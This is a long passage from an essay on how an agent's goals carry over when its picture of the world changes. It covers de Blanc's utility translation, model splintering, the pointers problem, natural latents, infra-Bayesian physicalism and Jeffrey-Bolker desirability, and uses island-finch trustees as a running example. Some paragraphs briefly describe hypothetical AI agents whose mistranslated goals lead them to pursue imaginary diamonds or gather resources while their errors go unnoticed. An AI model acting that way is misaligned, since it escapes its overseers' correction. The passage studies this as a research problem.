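De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. The right end has utility 1 and every other place has utility 0. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five places.

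A simple search program started from random maps and improved them bit by bit. It settled on several different solutions, and this was the best φ from ten runs:

| | New place 1 | New place 2 | New place 3 | New place 4 | New place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old place 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old place 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old place 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old place 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

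The old ends map to the new ends, and the new middle place is about half old place 2 and half old place 3. Applying the old utilities gives a utility of 1 to the fifth place, at the right end, and 0 to the rest, so the agent should walk there, as most people would expect.

No translation between these two corridors can fit perfectly, because crossing the old one takes three steps and crossing the new one takes four. If the agent steps right from new place 2, the new model puts it in new place 3. Going through the old model instead takes it from old place 2 to old place 3, which φ⁻¹ translates as new place 4 with probability 0.715 and new place 3 with probability only 0.283. A round trip between the models from the new middle place returns there only 28% of the time, although de Blanc's remark that a round trip nearly recovers the starting point is true at the ends.

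De Blanc acknowledges that the method is ad hoc, applies only to finite models of this kind, and takes too much computation for large ones. De Blanc leaves to others the problem of handling agents whose sensors or motors change, models with time steps of different lengths, and continuous models.

The corridor example shows a further difficulty. The old utility function gave 1 to the fourth place, which was both the right end and three steps from the left wall, but in the new corridor those are different places. De Blanc allows that, "stretching plausibility a bit", the agent might stand one step short of the end. The program matched the old goal to the end because the agent's sensors detect ends. If they had measured the distance to the left wall instead, place 4 in the new corridor would have looked exactly like the old goal.

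### Whether the map gives the right utilities

Some of de Blanc's readers have objected that the agent shouldn't need to construct φ, because the evidence that makes someone adopt a new world-model usually shows how the new model relates to the old one. Special relativity, for instance, came with rules for combining velocities and for turning accelerations into new velocities. Likewise, the geneticists who split the island finch can say which birds belong to which lineage.

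A more serious objection is that the translated utilities can be wrong even if the map between the old and new pictures is right. Suppose an agent believes that a line has ten positions and wants to get as far along it as possible, with utility equal to its position. It then learns that each position is really ten positions. If every block of ten new positions maps to one old position, all ten have the same utility, and the agent has no reason to move from the start of a block to its end. Yet an agent that wanted to get as far as possible along the line would presumably want to keep going.

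The reply is that φ gives probabilities, so it can change gradually from one place to the next and smooth out the steps in utility. This works only partly in the corridor example. If utility had risen evenly along the old corridor, from 0 to 1/3, 2/3 and 1, de Blanc's map would give the new places utilities of 0, 0.33, 0.50, 0.67 and 1. The middle place gets a sensible value, but the steps at the ends are twice as large as those in the middle, and nothing about the goal explains the difference.

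The averaging also needs a justification. Expected utility theory averages over outcomes when an agent doesn't know which one it will get, and the independence axiom supports doing so. But the agent in the corridor knows that it is in the middle of five places. The weights of about a half describe how much that place resembles old places 2 and 3, not the agent's uncertainty about which of them it is in. No axiom requires a thing's value to be the average of the values of the things it resembles. For example, someone may like both tea and coffee but dislike a mixture of the two.

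The critic who raised the staircase suggests choosing among the possible new utility functions by a prior that favours smooth, symmetrical or simple ones, while keeping the average over each block equal to the old utility. Such a prior expresses a meta-preference, a preference about how to extend one's preferences, which must come from outside de Blanc's procedure. For example, an agent that is cautious about risking one resource will be cautious about risking a newly discovered one only if its meta-preferences or its knowledge of how the two can be exchanged make it so.

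### An agent that never changes its world-model

Other readers have questioned whether the crisis would happen to a Bayesian agent. If the agent's prior and utility function are defined over the same world-model, the agent can never abandon that world-model, because it can only consider hypotheses within it. It will either become more and more confused or find a way to describe its strange observations in the old terms, and the utility function still applies in both cases.

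*Ontology identification problem*, an article on the AI alignment and mathematics website Arbital, illustrates this with an imaginary agent called AIXI-atomic. The agent has unlimited computing power but considers only universes made of indivisible classical atoms. Its goal is to maximise the amount of diamond, which it measures by counting carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, its simplest hypothesis is that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling what its camera shows. It will then try to make diamonds outside the simulation, in a world that doesn't exist, and it is not obvious what it would do in ours.

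So the reply is right that the utility function stays defined, but the agent ends up pursuing something that has nothing to do with actual diamonds. As Arbital points out, an agent that gives probability 0 to every universe made of quarks behaves exactly like one that gives all such universes the same utility. AIXI-atomic therefore acts as if it makes no difference what happens in any universe like ours. Trustees who could conceive of only one kind of island finch would be in a similar position. They would attribute the geneticists' results to contaminated samples and go on protecting a species that never existed.

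De Blanc's proposal avoids this outcome by giving the agent a probability distribution over many world-models, each with its own translated utility function. The translation still has to be good. If a failed translation leaves an agent with no way to affect its score, the agent could still be dangerous, because it might gather resources on the remote chance that it can change the score. A translation that is nearly right could be more dangerous than one that is completely wrong, because the agent would behave as expected in most situations and people might not notice the errors.

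### Goals that splinter

Stuart Armstrong calls the general phenomenon model splintering. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an interview on a podcast about AI alignment research, he defines it as what happens when the concepts underlying a goal break down, and gives the ether of nineteenth-century physics as an example. A less tidy example is honour, which people once treated as a single thing but which has since split into integrity, reputation, rank, chastity and more. A person who set out to live honourably would now have to decide which of these to pursue.

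Armstrong also defines this formally. Suppose a new model is more detailed than the old one, and a function q maps each new situation to the old situation it refines. A reward function R* on the new model is a refactoring of the old reward function R if R*(e) = R(q(e)) for every new situation e that has an old counterpart. There are usually many refactorings. Take a machine that earns reward for each red object in a factory where every red object is also smooth and every blue one is furry. "Count the red objects" and "count the smooth objects" both reproduce the old reward, and so does any weighted average of the two. But they give different rewards when a red, furry object appears. A reward function splinters when two natural ways of extending it disagree, and a machine that can detect the disagreement can use it as a signal to be cautious or ask somebody.

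Armstrong doubts that simple examples can show how to resolve such a disagreement. Suppose an agent has learned to make diamonds from carbon-12, the common form of carbon and the only form it has encountered. It is then given carbon-13, which is slightly heavier. Nothing it has learned determines whether a carbon-13 diamond counts as a diamond, and a formula that gave an answer would rely on an unstated assumption. Real goals usually come with more context. An agent that makes diamonds for wedding rings can ask whether carbon-13 would do for a ring. One that also cares about beauty might accept carbon-13, while one that also cares about purity might reject it. On this argument, the corridor is a misleading test because it leaves out the information that would settle the question. A detailed model of how the world should be might keep more of that information than a score does.

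The argument limits where de Blanc's method is useful. When two world-models match closely and the goal concerns something that both describe, such as the right end of the corridor, a structural map gives a reasonable default. In other cases the method still returns an answer, but it doesn't indicate that the answer is arbitrary.

Human goals are also incomplete, even in the world-model people start with. Wei Dai calls this the partial utility function problem in *Two More Decision Theory Problems for Humans*. Dai can only answer "I don't know" when asked to score certain situations, such as ones that involve unimaginably large numbers of people. These gaps remain after translation. If φ gives even 1% of its weight to an old state with no assigned utility, the weighted average for the new state is undefined too. The trustees may never have considered whether they would want the finch to flourish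 so well that it drove out the island's other birds, and they can't learn the answer from a better theory of finches.

De Blanc suggests that translation and incompleteness might be a single problem. The agent could have one large model instead of two, with utilities for only some of its states, and would have to generalise to the others. That is a fair description of the trustees after the geneticists' report, but it leaves open how to generalise.

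Dai adds that a person may have to carry values over to a new way of making decisions as well as to a new picture of the world. Someone who has been doing what "an environmentalist" would do may decide to weigh consequences instead. The values built into the old role may never have taken the form of a utility function, so a map like de Blanc's may have nothing to translate.

### What the parts of a goal refer to

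John Wentworth raises a related problem in *The Pointers Problem* for a human and an AI with different world-models. Wentworth idealises the human as a Bayesian expected utility maximiser with a causal model of the world, and the AI is supposed to help the human. Most of what people care about, such as trees and other people's happiness, consists of latent variables, which a person infers and doesn't directly observe. People also care about the real values of these variables, not only their own estimates. For example, they want distant strangers to be happy, not just to seem happy.

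The AI may predict badly if it uses the human's world-model, but a better model may not contain the variables in the human's utility function. Wentworth asks, for example, what the AI should do for someone who cares about the happiness of ghosts. The pointers problem is to find which variables in the world or in another world-model, if any, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and to say what "correspond" means. Showing the person pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking doesn't solve it. People would rank a world with a hidden genocide as highly as one without, because the pictures didn't show it, and the AI might conclude that they prefer genocides to be hidden from them.

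In a comment on *The Pointers Problem*, Abram Demski argues against imposing a general method of matching models from outside, because people have their own preferences about how to handle a mismatch. People often find that something they valued doesn't exist, and he thinks an AI should learn which ways of going on they would endorse. Wentworth agrees that there is no obviously correct answer when a concept has no counterpart in the other model, but thinks a general method can find the counterparts that do exist and report an error in the remaining cases. If someone lights incense for ghosts, the method could report that there are no ghosts, but it couldn't determine whether the person should keep lighting incense because they also like the smell.

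For cases where a counterpart exists, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes that when X turns out to consist of Y, one should by default feel about Y as one felt about X. In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, he imagines people who valued warmth for its own sake and then learned that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They might despair, concluding that only particles exist and warmth does not. Yudkowsky recommends that they instead conclude that warmth is real and made of moving particles, and go on valuing it.

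Yudkowsky offers this as a norm and doesn't claim to derive it. An agent that stops caring about warmth and one that cares about particle motion are both consistent, so requiring consistency doesn't favor either. He appeals instead to people who haven't yet settled the matter, who would probably rather not end up valuing nothing. This is persuasive, since few people would stop loving their children on learning that children are made of cells. But the rule requires a Y that takes over the whole role of X. Arbital acknowledges that things would be harder if people had valued the "heat" of chilli peppers and the heat of a fireplace as one thing. They might go on valuing both, or learning that they differ might change how they felt about one of them.

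### Attaching value to computations

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel try to make translation unnecessary. They consider giving every physical hypothesis its own map from physical states to the things the agent values, much as de Blanc does, but reject the idea. Their agent prefers simple hypotheses, and such maps are complicated. Once a hypothesis includes such a map, it also adds little complexity to tie physics to the agent's concerns in absurd ways, for instance by supposing that a fundamental constant will double if all the paperclips are red.

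In infra-Bayesian physicalism, the agent's goal is defined in terms of computations. The agent has beliefs about the physical world and about the results of computations, and a procedure called the bridge transform uses these beliefs to determine which computations the physical world carries out. The utility function (strictly, a loss function to be minimised) depends only on the results of computations and on which of them are carried out. Every physical theory can be assessed in those terms, so the agent can change theories without redefining its goal. If it wants diamonds, the relevant computations are simulations of the physics in which someone defined "diamond". "Infra-Bayesian" means that the agent works with a set of probability distributions and judges each option by the distribution under which it does worst.

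The bridge transform can establish that a computation is running, but it can never rule one out, since a closer look at the small-scale world might reveal more. An agent that prepares for the worst would therefore have to assume that any terrible computation was already running, whatever it did. To avoid this, Kosoy and Appel require utility functions to be monotonic, meaning that an additional computation can never make things worse. For a selfish agent, death is then the worst outcome, and creating more copies of itself never does harm. An agent that cares about others can't regard any world as worse than an empty one, where everything that matters has been destroyed, but most people can imagine a world full of suffering that they would consider worse than that.

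Kosoy and Appel suggest several responses, including that humans aren't perfect physicalists, that something is wrong with the formalism, and that one should simply accept the result. A year later, Kosoy still called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* changes the bridge transform to remove the condition. In effect, it starts from the possibilities in which as few computations run as the agent's beliefs allow, so an agent can count some computations as bad. Kosoy and Appel had considered a very similar change and expected it to interfere with learning, because it gives up a guarantee that a more detailed picture of the world never leaves the agent less certain about which computations are running. That guarantee matters here because the trustees got into difficulty by moving to a more detailed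 picture.

Both versions also require someone to specify which computations matter. Suppose the trustees had defined their goal by a simulation of an island with a single species of finch. They would have to decide whether an island with two lineages carries out all of that computation, half of it, or none. The theory gives them a common language for stating their original question but doesn't answer it.

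### Concepts that are sure to translate

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove when a concept is certain to survive a change of model. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's latent variable must account for everything that connects the two parts, so that someone who knew its value would learn nothing more about X₂ from seeing X₁. Wentworth and Lorell call this condition mediation. They ask when Alice can be sure that Bob's variable determines hers, whatever variable Bob uses.

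Her variable must also be redundant, meaning that we can work out its value from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. A variable that meets both conditions is called a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. We can work out the temperature from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once we know it, the detailed state of one chunk gives no further information about a distant one.

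Redundancy is sufficient because anything that can be determined from each part alone is information the parts share, and all shared information has to pass through Bob's variable. Redundancy is necessary because Bob might use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, since each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's variable must therefore be a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the result also holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

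This largely vindicates the translation view for goals that concern natural latents. If Alice's utility depends only on temperature, and Bob's variable determines temperature, her utility function carries over to Bob's model without loss, and nobody has to choose a map. The same would be true of de Blanc's agent with the temperature goal, provided its quantum model made the same predictions about two separate chunks of gas.

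However, natural latents don't always exist, and the finch shows how one can seem to. While the trustees believed in a single species, they could expect a large sample of birds from either the hills or the shore to reveal the species' typical traits, which would have been a natural latent. With two lineages, a sample of shore birds no longer reveals what hill birds are like. Each lineage may have its own natural latent, which one could estimate from either of two samples of that lineage, but "the island finch" doesn't have one across both. The theorem also doesn't cover the change of model, because the trustees' old and new models make different predictions about the samples. The theorem would point them to the two lineages as useful concepts for the future, but it wouldn't divide the old utility between them.

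### When one concept becomes two

The trustees' choice depends on that division. Restoration would save only the shore birds, so it is better than breeding only if their survival alone is worth more than 0.75.

Suppose the trustees use de Blanc's criterion to find that value and, for simplicity, consider only the part that matches observations. They look for finches at survey stations, half in the hills and half on the shore. In the old model, a visitor to a random station sees a finch with probability 0.8 if the species survives in the wild and 0 if it is extinct. In the new outcome, where only the shore birds survive, the probability is 0.4. The map reproduces this probability by treating the new outcome as a 50% chance of wild survival and a 50% chance of extinction, which gives it a utility of 0.5. Restoration then has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, compared with 0.45 for breeding,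 so the trust should choose breeding.

Suppose instead that all the stations had been on the shore. The probability of seeing a finch would be 0.8, the same as if the whole species had survived. The outcome would then map to wild survival and restoration would score 0.6, so the trust should restore the habitat. The trust's decision would therefore depend on where the survey stations were, which has no bearing on what the hill birds are worth.

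A better map of the finches' biology would remove this accident, but it would still describe only how the lineages resemble the old species and how they behave. Arbital makes the same point about chimpanzees. Someone who values persons and then learns which mental abilities make up a person has to decide how much to care about a creature that has only some of them. They would still have to decide even if they knew every fact about the chimpanzee's brain, because deciding what counts as a person is already a value judgement.

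The trustees could return to the fact-learning view and treat each translation as a candidate utility function. On one candidate the hill birds have most of the value, on another the shore birds do, and on a third the trust fails unless both survive. Some AI systems already combine a revisable world-model with several possible goals. *OPINE-World* (2026), an agent for the puzzle games of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, keeps a description of the kinds of objects in a game and a list of hypotheses about the goal. But a game has a winning condition, which determines which hypothesis is correct. The trustees have the founder's letters, and the founder didn't know there were two lineages.

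The letters might still help if they included a reason for saving the finch that applied to only one lineage, such as its song if only the hill birds sang. If they included no reason, the trustees could accept that several extensions are possible and act on a cautious mixture of them, as *Reward splintering for AI design* recommends when even people's meta-preferences are ambiguous. They would then have to decide how much weight to give each lineage.

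## The view that utilities belong to propositions, not to whole worlds

De Blanc's method and its rivals start from a list of scored outcomes and are meant to produce scores for the next list. Richard Jeffrey's followers think an agent doesn't need such a list, because it can value propositions directly. A proposition can be as vague or as detailed as the trustees' thinking, and they can value it before they have worked out every way it might come true.

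Abram Demski defends this view in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020). Despite the title, he stays close to expected utility theory but rejects one interpretation of it, which he calls reductive utility.

### Reductive utility

On the reductive picture, a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, and an agent's beliefs are about which world is actual. A utility function assigns each world a number. The function is also computable, meaning that a computer program given a description of a world could calculate its utility to any desired accuracy. Demski had not seen anyone defend the whole picture in writing, but he thinks many people assume a good part of it.

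A description of the universe in terms of particles has no term for finches, so the trustees' utility function would need a procedure for finding finches among the particles and another for telling wild finches from tame ones. The reductive picture also implies that trustees who knew every physical fact could not still wonder whether wildness mattered. The fact-learning view pairs each state with a candidate utility function, and the reductive picture allows this only if something physical, such as a structure in the trustees' brains, determines which candidate is right.

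### Desirability

Jeffrey published his alternative in 1965, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied its axioms. Actions, states and outcomes are all propositions in this theory, and every proposition has both a probability P and a desirability V, the value the agent puts on its being true. If A and B cannot both be true, then

V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Suppose the trustees give wild survival and tame survival a probability of 0.3 each, and value them at 1 and 0.5 as before. The desirability of "the finch survives" is then (0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5) / 0.6 = 0.75. If they come to think tame survival is much more likely, with a probability of 0.5 compared with 0.1 for wild survival, the desirability falls to 0.58. News that the finch had survived would be less welcome, even though the trustees value wild and tame survival the same as before.

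"The trust restores the habitat" is also a proposition. Its desirability is an average over what would be true if the trust restored the habitat, which gives the familiar 0.6. The weights in this average treat the choice as evidence about what will happen, and some decision theorists object that an agent should care about what its choice causes. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, replies that even if the objection is sound for a theory of choice, it doesn't apply to the theory as an account of what is valuable. Demski's argument uses the theory as an account of value.

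Savage needed outcomes whose value didn't depend on anything uncertain. One of his examples was a refreshing swim with friends. Broome points out that a swimmer may get cramp and then drown, so the value of the swim depends on how likely these things are. The trustees' 0.5 for tame survival likewise includes a guess about how healthy aviary birds would be. Bolker's axioms assume that every proposition can be divided into more specific ones without end. A complete world would be a proposition with nothing left to specify, so Bolker's version has none.

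The reductive picture starts with the utilities of worlds and derives the value of everything else from them. Jeffrey requires only that the value an agent gives a proposition be the probability-weighted average of the values of the cases it divides into. Demski finds it hard to believe that people have a utility function, even approximately, but easier to believe that they have "expectations on propositions".

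This approach also avoids requiring an agent to rank impossible actions, as Savage's theory does. Jeffrey's agent compares only propositions, with the probabilities it actually gives them. Observers can still recover those probabilities from its preferences. Suppose the trustees think it equally good if only the hill birds survive or only the shore birds do. If they would rather hear "only the hill birds survive or the finch is extinct" than the same sentence about the shore birds, they must think it more probable that only the hill birds survive, because that makes extinction less likely if the sentence is true. But preferences determine probabilities and values less tightly than in Savage's theory. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, note that different pairs of probability and value functions can represent the same agent equally well.

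### When a proposition splits

Valuing propositions helps with some changes of world-model. If physicists replace particles with fields, the trustees can still believe and value "the finch survives", and they have no utility function over particles that would need translating.

The geneticists' discovery is harder to deal with because it splits the proposition in two. Suppose the trustees don't yet know which birds restoration would help. They think that if finches survive in the wild, it is equally likely that both lineages will survive and that only the shore birds will. If wild survival is still worth 1, the values of the two new propositions must average 1. This rule lets the trustees value both lineages at 1.2 and the shore birds alone at 0.8, but it also allows 1.5 and 0.5. Then they learn that restoration would save only the shore birds. On the first valuation, restoration scores 0.6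 × 0.8 = 0.48, more than breeding's 0.45. On the second it scores 0.3, and the trust should breed. The trustees might also decide that the original 1 was a mistake, since they chose it before they knew what wild survival covered.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) extends Jeffrey and Bolker's framework with an operation for such refinements. In one example, an arborist and a baker begin with only a general idea of cooperating. When they consider particular ways of dividing things up, they find that both do better if the arborist takes the seeds and the baker takes the rind. The finer values come from what each party wants the material for. The trustees don't want finches for the sake of anything else, so they can't work out the value of the hill birds in this way.

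### A button that nobody may ever press

The requirement that utility be computable rules out some goals that look simple. Demski takes his example from the procrastination paradox. An agent gets a utility of 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. We can write each possible world as an infinite string of digits, one for each day, with a 1 on the day the agent presses the button and a 0 on every other day. A program can read along the string and output 10 when it reaches a 1. But if every digit is 0, the program reads forever and outputs nothing, because a 1 might follow any finite run of zeros.

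A program that halts has read only finitely many digits, so a computable utility function can't depend much on what happens after some point. If the founder wanted the finch never to die out, no finite record could show that the trust had succeeded, so a computable utility function couldn't represent the trust's purpose. Defenders of reductive utility might be glad to exclude such goals, since they lead to paradoxes.

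Jeffrey's agent can update its expected utility without evaluating an endless string. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1/2 that it will never press the button, 1/4 that it will do so on the first day, 1/8 on the second, and so on. Its expected utility is 0. After one day without a press, the probability that it will ever press the button falls to 1/3 and its expected utility to −3.3. After two days they are 1/5 and −6. Each update takes a little arithmetic, although no program could compute the utility of every world. (An agent with these beliefs would press the button at once, because that guarantees a utility of 10.) Demski uses this example to show how to update such preferences consistently, and doesn't claim that it solves the paradox.

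### Changing one's mind without certain evidence

The agent with the button was certain each day that it had not pressed it. Jeffrey also wanted a rule for evidence that leaves an agent unsure what it has observed. If an experience changes the probability of some proposition E without making it certain, his rule for any other proposition X is

P_new(X) = P(X | E) · P_new(E) + P(X | not E) · P_new(not E).

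On the fact-learning view, feeling nothing in the aviary raised the trustees' probability that wildness matters to 0.8, and delight would have lowered it to 0.2. But feelings can be hard to read. If the trustees are only 70% sure that they felt nothing, Jeffrey's rule gives a probability of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. This is below the two-thirds threshold for giving up breeding, so the visit no longer changes their plan.

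Jeffrey's rule still holds the 0.8 and 0.2 fixed, a condition called rigidity. In *Radical Probabilism*, also from 2020, Demski follows Jeffrey in arguing that a rational agent may change those figures too. The usual argument for Bayes' rule is that if an agent updates in some other way, a bookmaker could offer it a series of bets on which it is sure to lose. But the bookmaker has to know beforehand how the agent will update, so the argument applies only to an agent that has settled on a rule in advance. It doesn't cover an agent that changes its mind in a way that neither it nor the bookmaker could foresee, perhaps because it has had longer to think. Demski calls such changes fluid updates.

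Unlike the fact-learning view, this view allows the trustees to decide, after some thought, that delight in an aviary is no evidence about their values, and to replace the 0.8 and 0.2 with 0.5 and 0.5.

Some constraints remain. An agent's present probability must equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have later, so if the trustees foresee that they will come to favour wildness, they must already favour it somewhat more. Their beliefs must also settle eventually, because a bookmaker could profit from someone who wavered for ever. No update can raise a probability from zero.

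Demski doesn't think an agent should trust whatever it believes next. It might trust the result of thinking for another hour, but not the result of taking a psychedelic pill, even though both could lead to the same new probabilities. The betting arguments don't distinguish the two, so an agent needs its own idea of what counts as thinking well, and Demski admits that people can't specify theirs. Two trustees might have identical probabilities and desirabilities even if one came to care more about the hill birds after long reflection and the other after a donor's flattery.

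*Radical Probabilism* is mainly about belief. Richard Bradley's *The kinematics of belief and desire* (2007) extends Jeffrey's approach to preferences. It treats a change of preference as a judgement, in which the agent makes up their mind, rather than as the mechanical result of adding information to fixed desires.

### Valuations as market prices

Demski prefers to base his view on logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to statements that one hasn't yet proved or disproved. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains it with a stock market. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the statement is the price at which the reasoner will buy or sell the share. The reasoner is a logical inductor if, roughly, no trader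 that has limited computing time and will risk only a limited amount can make unlimited profits from those prices.

*Logical Induction* (2016) proves that a program can meet this standard. For any trader, there are prices at which it doesn't trade because they match its own estimates. The program combines the possible traders into one "supertrader", adding more of them each day, and sets prices at which the supertrader doesn't trade.

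Demski proposes treating utility as another quantity that the agent estimates in this way. The agent keeps a current estimate of each proposition's utility, so it needs no function from worlds to numbers. It may revise these estimates however it likes, as long as they don't become too easy to exploit. The trustees could therefore change the value they put on the shore birds by thinking about it, without new evidence.

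This gives the trustees more freedom than Jeffrey's rule does. Under that rule, the value of "the finch survives" can change only when the probabilities of wild and tame survival change. In a logical inductor, the value of wild survival can change too. But the market constrains values less than it constrains mathematical beliefs. When a proof settles a sentence, traders who bet against a bad price profit, but no proof will settle what the shore birds are worth. Traders can make the trustees' valuations consistent with one another and make them converge, without determining which figures they converge to.

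The button raises a similar problem. In versions where delay brings some benefit, a logical inductor might put off pressing the button forever while remaining confident that it would eventually press it. Nothing it observed would refute that belief. Demski accepts that this is coherent, but adds that people might strongly object to a machine that behaved this way.

### Kosoy's objections and Demski's concession

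In a review of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Vanessa Kosoy agrees that an agent shouldn't have to redefine its goals whenever physics improves. But she thinks Jeffrey and Bolker offer at best a hint of a solution. A complete theory would have to specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions and how it revises their desirabilities after an observation. It would also need a proof that such an agent behaves well. She also thinks giving up utility functions is unnecessary, since infra-Bayesian physicalism, which she helped create, keeps them.

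The objection about revision has a partial answer. If the trustees already have a proposition E for what they observe, then on learning E they can value A as they previously valued "A and E". This rule doesn't help when they observe something for which they had never formed a proposition, such as "only the shore lineage survives", which is when they most need a rule. In that case, Kosoy's objection about language is decisive, because the axioms start from a set of propositions that the agent already has.

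Kosoy also doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions, or that Jeffrey's theory makes them easy to handle. The agent with the button could update its expectations easily only because its probabilities followed a simple pattern. Suppose instead that someone generates a random computer program by tossing a coin, and that the agent presses the button on day n if the program halts after n steps. Anyone can simulate this process one day at a time, but the probability that the agent ever presses the button is Chaitin's constant, the probability that a random program halts, which no program can compute. The agent therefore can't calculate the expectation it should act on. A logical inductor would still produce an estimate, but Demski acknowledges that logical induction doesn't guarantee correct beliefs about whether programs halt, even in the long run.

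When a reader asked why computability mattered to the argument, Demski conceded that he had combined three separate points and "set up a false dichotomy for illustration". The first two points are that an agent can have beliefs about events without an underlying set of worlds, and that it can value events directly too. The third is that uncomputable utility functions seem less strange on this view. Kosoy's random program is an objection only to the third point, while the case of the finch trustees relies only on the first two.

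### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

If propositions have both probabilities and values, some propositions might be about value. "Tame survival would be good" could then have a probability like any other, and learning a goal would mean changing that probability. David Lewis argued that this account fails if the strength of a desire is supposed to equal the probability that its object is good.

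In *Desire as belief* (1988), Lewis imagines that your philosophy department is choosing between two candidates. Neiss is your old friend and would be a pleasant colleague. Meane is unpleasant but slightly better at philosophy, and you vote for him because you believe hiring him would be good. Lewis's opponent concludes that a belief has moved you to act against your desires. Lewis replies that some desires are cold, and that you also had a cold desire to hire the best candidate.

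He then tries to show that the opponent's theory is inconsistent. *Desire as belief II* (1996) gives the simplest version of the argument. In what follows, A° is the proposition that A would be good, and desirability ranges from 0 to 1.

1. A rational agent always desires A exactly as much as it believes that A would be good, so V(A) = P(A°).
2. This remains true after the agent learns A. Its desire for A is then P(A° | A).
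3. Learning that A is true doesn't change how desirable A is. Lewis's critics call this assumption Invariance.
4. So P(A° | A) = P(A°). The truth of A is no evidence about whether A is good.
5. Even if step 4 holds at first, ordinary learning can make it false.

Let A be "the finches survive tame", and suppose that each of the four combinations of truth values for A and A° has a probability of 1/4. Then P(A°) and P(A° | A) are both 1/2, as step 4 requires. Now the trustees learn only that at least one of A and A° is true. This rules out the combination in which both are false and leaves the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. P(A°) rises to 2/3, while P(A° | A) is still 1/2. The desirability of tame survival should be 2/3 according to step 1 and 1/2 according to steps 2 and 3. Lewis concludes that step 1 is false.

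### The replies

*Defending desire-as-belief* (Price 1989) changes step 1. In Price's version, an agent desires A to the degree that it believes A would be good, given that A is true, so V(A) = P(A° | A). In the example this is 1/2 both before and after the news. Lewis answered that Price's formula amounts to V(A) = P(G | A), where G is the proposition that something objectively good happens, so all rational agents would ultimately want the same thing. *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* (Campbell 2017) defends a similar formula by pointing out that each agent can have its own G. For the trust, G might be the proposition that the trust fulfils its founder's purpose.

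Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, show that the original thesis is consistent if facts are separated from values. They describe each possibility as a pair, made up of the facts and what is good, and multiply the probabilities of the two parts to get the probability of the pair. Learning a fact then never changes a belief about value, so step 4 stays true. Their result covers only purely factual evidence, which excludes the troublesome news that "A or A°" is true, because that news mixes fact and value.

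This version would prevent the trustees from learning their goal. If facts are never evidence about values, the founder's letters and the aviary can't help them decide whether wildness matters. Bradley and List also describe the option of accepting that facts and values are correlated and giving up Invariance. They imagine people who are poor sprinters but good high-jumpers, and so would like the high jump to count for more in judging athletes. If these people learned that they were about to run a fast 100 metres, they might prefer it to count for less. The fact-learning view needs such correlations, so it has to reject either step 1 or step 3.

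Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, argue that step 3 contradicts the theory Lewis was using. Jeffrey's desirability measures how welcome the news of A would be. A is no news to someone already certain of it, so its desirability for them equals that of a tautology such as "A or not A". Jeffrey set the tautology's desirability at zero, and Bradley and Stefánsson acknowledge that Invariance fails because of this choice of scale. The trustees instead set extinction at 0 and wild survival at 1. On that scale, learning that the finches have survived tame doesn't change the value of tame survival, so Invariance holds and the trustees must reject step 1.

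Bradley and Stefánsson give a good reason not to equate how desirable something is with the probability that it is good. They imagine that two equally dear friends, Ann and Bob, have fallen overboard. We are almost certain that saving Ann would be good, and equally certain about Bob. Saving both is about twice as desirable as saving one, but no probability can be twice a number close to 1. The trustees may likewise be sure that wild and tame survival would both be good, and still value one twice as much as the other.

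Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposes that a rational person desires things in proportion to their expected goodness, and argues that this is consistent with decision theory. The fact-learning view already worked this way. The trustees' 0.675 for breeding was the average of its scores under two candidate utility functions, not the probability that breeding was good. If the truth of a proposition is evidence about which candidate is right, the trustees can weight the candidates by their probabilities given that proposition, much as Price does. Lewis's argument doesn't refute this calculation. However, Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, proves that Broome's thesis is compatible with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases, so its defenders have to give up at least one of those conditions.

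Hájek and Pettit avoid Lewis's result by letting the meaning of "good" depend on the agent's state of mind. A° can then be a different proposition after each update, so its probability can keep matching the agent's desire. Lewis thought this too easy, because there will usually be some proposition with the required probability. Hájek and Pettit reply that several established theories of ethics make goodness or rightness depend on the agent in this way. But their solution is awkward for anyone who thinks goals are facts to be learned. If "tame survival would be good" expresses one proposition before the aviary visit and another afterwards, a higher probability for the second doesn't mean the trustees have learned anything about the first.

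## The view that some changes of goal are not updates on evidence

A logical inductor can revise the value it puts on the shore birds without observing anything new. Some decision theorists and philosophers go further and think that people acquire goals, lose them and make them more exact in ways that don't involve finding out what they wanted all along. On their account, there may have been nothing for the trustees to find out when they came to care about the forest instead of the finch.

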